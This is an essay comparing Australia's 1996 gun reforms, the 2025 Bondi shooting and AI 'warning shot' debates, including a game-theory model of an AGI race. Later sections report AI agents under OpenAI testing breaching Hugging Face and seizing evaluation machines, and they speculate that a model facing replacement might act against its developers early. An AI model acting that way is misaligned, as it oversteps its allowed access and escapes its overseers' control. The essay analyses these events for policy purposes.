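In the University of Sydney's *Gun laws stopped mass shootings in Australia* (2018), Philip Alpers, one of the researchers, put the odds against luck at "200,000 to one". This overstates the result, because a p-value is the chance of a gap at least this extreme if the rate never changed, not the chance that the rate never changed. The calculation also cannot show what changed the rate.

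McPhedran objected that the late 1980s and early 1990s were abnormal and that Australia had returned to the quieter pattern before 1987. Four of the 13 shootings did happen in 1987, and only two in the eight years before. At that lower rate, the expected number of shootings in 18 years is 4.5, and the chance of none is e^(−4.5), or about one in 90. Luck is far more plausible at this rate than at the one behind the headline figure, but still unlikely. An estimate based on two shootings is very uncertain.

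McPhedran and Baker (2011) pointed out that New Zealand also had no mass shootings for more than a decade after February 1997, although it had no similar ban. Ramchand and Saunders were not persuaded, because New Zealand had tightened its own laws in 1992. The period without mass shootings ended in 2019, when an Australian living in New Zealand carried out the Christchurch attack with semi-automatic rifles that he could not have owned legally in Australia.

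Australia's run without a mass shooting ended in 2018, when a man killed six members of his family at Osmington, Western Australia. Counting Bondi Beach in 2025, the country has had two mass shootings in the almost 30 years since the laws were passed, compared with one every 16 months before. The laws probably caused much of that drop, but there are too few cases to say how much.

### Compliance and gun numbers after 1996

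The bans on rapid-fire rifles and shotguns have lasted. After a gunman killed two students at Monash University in Melbourne in 2002, governments extended the reforms by restricting handguns, and a second buyback in 2003 collected 68,727 of them.

Other parts of the agreement did less well, because each state decided how closely to follow it. In the University of Sydney's *3 facts about gun laws in Australia* (2017), Alpers found that no state had fully complied. In 2018 Tasmania's government promised to relax its gun laws, despite protests from Port Arthur survivors, but dropped the plan a few months later. *Gun control in Australia* (2025), a report by the Australia Institute, a think tank, assessed the states and territories against six criteria. No state or territory met all six, and Queensland, South Australia, the Northern Territory and the Australian Capital Territory met none.

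The national register is the clearest failure. The Australia Institute's *Australian gun control* (2025) found that it still did not exist 29 years after the agreement. Governments agreed to pay for one only in December 2023, a year after attackers shot dead two police officers and a neighbour at Wieambilla, Queensland, and they planned to finish it by 2028. A ban takes effect when owners give up their guns, but a register needs years of funding and work on shared computer systems, long after public attention has moved on.

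Registered guns fell from 3.2 million in 1996 to 2.2 million in 2001, but returned to 3.2 million by 2017 and now exceed four million. Reducing the total was never an explicit aim of the NFA. Australia's population has grown by about half since 1996, so there are now about 15 registered guns for every 100 people, down from 17.6.

The share of Australians with a gun licence fell from 6.5 per cent in 1997 to 3.6 per cent in 2016, and each licence holder now has more than four guns on average. Having fewer homes with a gun probably helps prevent suicide, but it does less to prevent mass shootings, because one licence holder can arm several people.

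### Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 a father and son shot and killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, in Australia's deadliest mass shooting since Port Arthur. Chapman (2026) writes in *decent law abiding shooters pose no public risk oh wait* that the father held a gun licence and owned six registered guns, which he shared with his unlicensed son. The 1996 agreement had set no limit on how many guns one person could own.

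At first governments moved about as quickly as they had in 1996. The day after the attack, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, met state and territory leaders, and they agreed to strengthen the laws. Four days later he announced a national buyback. New South Wales passed its own law before Christmas, limiting most licence holders to four guns. In January 2026 the federal parliament passed laws for the buyback and for tighter licence checks.

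In 1996 a conservative government imposed the laws on its own voters, with Labor's support, but in 2026 Labor was in power and most of the Coalition opposed the federal gun law. Chapman complains that Bridget McKenzie of the Nationals and Barnaby Joyce, who had recently joined One Nation, revived 30-year-old arguments about law-abiding owners. Chapman replies that the killers in ten mass shootings, including Port Arthur and Bondi, had no record of violence or documented mental illness beforehand.

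In the days after the attack, former prime minister Howard also criticised the government's response, describing the focus on guns as an attempted diversion from antisemitism. Attribution, meaning public agreement on what caused a disaster and therefore on what to regulate, had been much simpler in 1996. The Port Arthur gunman had no political cause, so the debate quickly settled on weapons. The Bondi attackers targeted Jews, and many people thought hatred and extremism mattered more than gun law.

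Money caused further delay. The federal government had paid for the whole 1996 buyback, but this time it asked the states to share the cost. The ACT, which has only about 23,000 guns, committed early but then negotiated for months. Under the final deal, the federal government will pay 75 per cent of the buyback and administrative costs and the full cost of destroying the guns, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026).

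On 26 August 2026, more than eight months after the attack, Albanese and all eight state and territory leaders signed an updated NFA, the first revision since 2017. Xinhua's *Australian leaders sign agreement to strengthen gun laws* (2026) reports that the agreement limits gun licences to Australian citizens and bans making 3D-printed guns. In April, a royal commission on antisemitism had urged governments to prioritise both the agreement and the buyback. At the signing, only New South Wales and the ACT had agreed to run buybacks.

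In late October, New South Wales was still the only state to have joined the scheme, according to The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026). Western Australia, though outside the scheme, had brought in its own limits on gun ownership before Bondi. Public health experts quoted in The Point's *Public health experts warn Australia's patchwork gun laws put communities at risk* (2026) see a growing divide between the states.

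New South Wales began collecting guns at six police stations on 2 November. Owners can get up to A$1,000 for a gun in the first phase and up to A$10,000 for more valuable ones in a second phase from early 2027. Hundreds of thousands of guns could eventually be handed in.

The scheme may end early. The Queenslander's *Gun debate fires up with reload on buyback pushback* (2026) reports that in September the New South Wales opposition proposed halting the buyback and reviewing the new restrictions, and that critics accused the Liberals of abandoning their earlier support for stronger laws. By mid-November, less than a year after the attack, a Bondi survivor was defending the restrictions at a parliamentary hearing on a push to repeal them. The state holds its next election in March 2027.

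## What the comparison implies for AI

Published comparisons between gun control and AI regulation are rare, and few concern disasters. *The Authoritarian Mind*, an undated article on the gun rights site Shooting News Weekly, argues that bans and licensing fail for guns and would fail for AI. In May 2026, Andrew Leigh, who co-wrote the 2010 study of the buyback, gave a lecture in Tasmania on human extinction but did not mention Port Arthur. The published text, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), mentions guns only in a remark that people are often "better at inventing the rifle than the gun safe".

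The debates over gun control and AI regulation overlapped after a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. An 18-year-old killed eight people. *Could stronger AI regulation have prevented the Tumbler Ridge tragedy?* (Young, 2026) cites reports that the attacker may have sought information or guidance from ChatGPT. A civil lawsuit now concerns OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities. In response to the shooting, Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026) proposed guns that use AI to prevent such attacks.

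Most writers on AI warning shots argue from other disasters, such as Three Mile Island, COVID-19 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### Would a disaster bring strict rules?

In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (2022), a writer using the name lc argued that an AI disaster would bring regulation. No deaths have been conclusively linked to the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, yet in lc's account, the rules that followed made new American plants too expensive to build. COVID-19 killed millions but led to little effort to prevent another pandemic, which lc attributes to the public seeing it as a natural event. If an AI system from Google or Facebook killed large numbers of people, lc argues, the public would have a company to blame, and politicians would compete to condemn it.

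Readers replied that a country can prevent meltdowns at home by regulating its own plants, while AI projects could move abroad or continue in secret. The anti-nuclear movement was also large. One reader suggested that a government might stop the public from buying AI chips but let the big laboratories continue. Sandy Hook is another difficulty for lc's argument, because everyone knew what kind of weapon the gunman had used and Congress still passed no major law.

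Other writers think a disaster would achieve little unless people had prepared for it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak had caused COVID-19, but most of this research continued. Prepared advocates can apparently use even an unrelated disaster. The supplement notes that American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the 11 September attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them.

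Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, describes how people could fail to attribute a disaster to AI. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals first blame power cuts and faulty updates, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the cause. Elmore concludes that campaigners must explain the risk beforehand so that people recognise such an event when it happens. Australia's gun control campaigners had done similar work for years before Port Arthur.

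Preparation does not determine whether a government will tighten or loosen regulation after a disaster. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a 2026 post, describes the American reaction to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year Congress had passed a law putting billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An AI disaster could likewise make the United States speed up if people saw it as a sign of falling behind China, just as some American states loosened their gun laws after shootings.

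A third group of writers believes that no disaster is needed to bring regulation. Mass shootings seldom threaten lawmakers, but an AI system that escaped human control could kill them too. On this view, politicians who understood the danger would treat it like a possible war, just as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one.

But leaders have to believe in the danger first. Even then, Leigh's lecture suggests, they might do little, because nobody sees a disaster that has been prevented and each country can hope that others will pay. Leigh cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which people who care only about themselves would still spend more than 8 per cent of GDP on reducing AI's existential risk. Actual spending is nowhere near that level. The US government's main AI safety body, CAISI, has about $15 million a year, according to the careers charity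 80,000 Hours (2026).

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will very likely arrive within 20 years, but still defends waiting. In Wiblin (2025), *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, Ball says democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". Australia's reaction in 1996 fits this view, since it made later shootings less likely even though it came too late for the 35 people who died.

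### Eight criteria for a warning shot

In 2026, AI safety researchers who want to halt frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for predicting whether a warning shot would lead to effective action against superintelligence:

- **Likely:** the event is plausible, given what people know now.
- **Timely:** it happens while governments can still prevent something worse.
- **Visceral:** it makes a strong impression.
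- **Sudden:** the harm comes quickly, so people do not get used to it by degrees.
- **Unexpected:** it differs enough from what people predicted to make them think again.
- **Attribution:** people believe that AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- **Backlash:** people turn against further AI development instead of demanding more AI for protection.
- **Response availability:** well-placed advocates have a legitimate policy ready.

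The researchers applied the first seven criteria to pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks on infrastructure. They left out the eighth because it depends little on the type of event. They did not discuss guns, so the two gun columns below apply their criteria to new cases. The AI column follows their reasoning except in its last row.

| Criterion | Port Arthur | Sandy Hook | AI-assisted attack on infrastructure |
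|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Yes | Yes | Yes, since attackers already use AI agents |
| Timely | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Yes | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, since smaller attacks may make it seem normal |
| Unexpected | Partly: shootings were familiar, but not on this scale | Partly: shootings were familiar, but not with so many young victims | Doubtful, after years of predictions |
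| Attribution | Yes, to rapid-fire guns | Disputed | Probable, though a hostile state might take the blame |
| Backlash | Strong, in all major parties | Strong but divided by party | Doubtful, since AI also helps defenders |
| Response availability | Yes | Yes | Partly: bills exist, but without wide agreement |

Physical damage is a poor guide to how viscerally people will react to a cyberattack. The 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, although it did not affect the pipeline's control systems. A 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little impression abroad, except on security experts.

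The criteria capture part of the difference between Port Arthur and Sandy Hook, but they leave out veto points, which stopped background checks in 2013 despite majority support. Howard had leverage over the states, while Obama had little over Republican senators. A ninth criterion would be whether supporters can get a law past everyone able to stop it. Australia's national gun register remains unfinished, so a tenth might be whether governments will still be carrying out the law years later.

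### Why a race could continue after a disaster

A disaster might also fail to slow AI because each developer fears losing to a rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this as a race between two players, such as the United States and China, to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

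Leader = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

Follower = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

V is the value of AGI, π is the probability that it is safe, and S is the share of the value that goes to the follower. D is what a catastrophe would cost each player, and I is the leader's investment. The term (1 − π)·D appears in both lines because a catastrophe hits both players, whichever of them caused it. When a player compares leading with following, that term cancels out. Leading is better whenever V exceeds:

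I / ((1 − 2S)·π)

D does not appear in this threshold. But the leader expects to gain overall only if V exceeds a second threshold, which rises with D:

(I + (1 − π)·D) / ((1 − S)·π)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), AGI has an even chance of being safe (π = 0.5), I is 1 and D is 10. The first threshold is then 2 and the second is 12. If AGI is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 3.5 and the follower expects to lose 5, so each player would rather lead. If D rises to 100, the expected losses become 48.5 and 50. Leading is still better by 1.5, but the second threshold rises to 102. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose.

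Nuclear deterrence works differently. A country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan concludes that a warning shot alone will not slow the race, because it only raises the players' estimate of D. But under the formula, a disaster could slow the race if it also convinced players that AGI is less likely to be safe. If that lowered π from 0.5 to 0.25 in the example, the first threshold would double from 2 to 4. Some players would then hold back because the prize had become less certain, not because of the shared danger, which would still cancel out.

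The cancellation holds only if a catastrophe would harm both players equally and is equally likely whoever deploys. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D makes leading more attractive. In the example, a risk of catastrophe 10 percentage points lower than the rival's adds 1 to the benefit of leading when D is 10, and 10 when D is 100. By the same logic, a player that thought its rival's system was safer would hold back.

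The model also assumes that the rival will deploy if the first player does not. If neither deployed, both would get zero, which is better than losing 3.5 or 5. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), mutual restraint is stable once the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, when restraint is still possible. The two models therefore differ mainly on whether the United States and China can still make a deal that each trusts the other to keep.

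Law could change the payoffs. Tan proposes that a leader put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without an independent safety certificate. The liability would have to be twice D to match what would be best for both players together. Tan admits nobody could pay that much, though a smaller sum would still help. The alternative is to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 45 per cent of it.

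### The Hugging Face breach and the response

The closest thing to a test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their evaluation. According to 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argued that the breach unfolded almost as an attempted AI takeover would. However, the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome or try to take full control.

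Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It paused training of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Both pauses were voluntary, and the company decided when they ended. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI also released its Astra model although tests could not show that it was safe. The pauses suggest that a developer in a race will sometimes stop for a few weeks. They do not directly test Tan's model, which concerns deployment.

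Congress has passed no law in response. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted a bill on safety testing in April, before the breach. By late September it had stalled along with dozens of others, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a "kill switch" law after the breach but could not attract enough support. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. It has not become law either, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

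The EU already had an AI Act, but it did not clearly cover the breach because it largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe. Parekh adds that the European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people.

The breach does not refute lc, whose argument was about disasters that kill large numbers of people, but it shows that an alarming event with a known company behind it is not enough to bring regulation. The drafted bill shows that having a proposal ready is not enough either, as the 1994 assault weapons text showed after Sandy Hook. The third group can point to how much public concern grew without mass deaths, but President Donald Trump has called AI safety risks a "hoax".

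In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Trump had said he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. The 2013 background check amendment fell short of a lower threshold. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks tough AI rules lack the support to override a veto, and that slowing the AI race meaningfully would probably take another shock at least as big as the Hugging Face breach.

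Congress may again do less than public support suggests. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Giella that 81 per cent of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety. That figure does not measure how many would change their vote over the issue. Touchberry (2026) found in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* that lawmakers disagree even within their own parties. According to O'Rourke (2026), Senate Democrats also kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had called for aggressive AI regulation.

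Smaller measures are more likely to pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter rules. Wiblin suggests protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to guard their models against theft, and funding CAISSI through spending bills that Congress has to pass. Wiblin also wants stronger proposals ready for the next shock, such as placing government auditors inside AI companies.

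After Sandy Hook, the main new laws came from the states. Congress could keep states from playing the same role for AI by passing the Obernolte–Trahan bill, which would override some state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, opposes the bill as written but thinks a version with narrower limits on states and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### How AI differs from guns

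Australia could ban semi-automatic rifles whatever other countries allowed, and the ban made its people safer. A country that restricts AI on its own gives up some of the benefits but remains exposed to systems built elsewhere. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) therefore argues for a pact between the United States and China, but expects that the attempt to regulate AI will in all probability fail. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. In November he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

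National law could still help bring about a pact. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, told 80,000 Hours that American regulation at home would be a costly and therefore credible signal to Beijing, but he thinks China's own view of the risks matters more.

A shooting leaves little doubt about which weapon killed people, but investigators may struggle to establish what part AI played in a pandemic or a cyberattack. People may also blame AI without good evidence. Outages that hit Microsoft and US air travel in November 2026 added to public worry about AI, although the government said the incidents were not linked.

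A buyback would not work for software, because anyone who handed in a downloaded model could keep a copy. Governments could more easily control the chips and data centres that developers need to train new models. Tom Milton, whose company builds tools for checking how AI chips are used, told 80,000 Hours that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on the problem. He said that if the two countries agreed to a pause next month, they could verify it only by shutting data centres down entirely.

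Some differences make AI easier to regulate. Hundreds of thousands of Australians had to give up guns, and many of them voted for the governing parties. A limit on training the most advanced models would fall directly on a few companies. Those companies have money and influence, but they could not punish a government at the polls as rural gun owners did in Queensland.

The most serious difference is that governments may never get a survivable disaster to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their supplement that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attack that people could stop. If so, any earlier disaster would involve a weaker system, and companies could present it as a reason to build better AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies could say the world needed more advanced AI to defend against pandemics.

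*Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful that a warning would come. Developers replace models often, so a system that expected to lose its current goals might act before it was strong enough to succeed. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system could misjudge what it can do and fail in public. The Hugging Face breach made this more plausible. One reader commented afterwards that the AI safety community might have been in a better position if more people had read the post.
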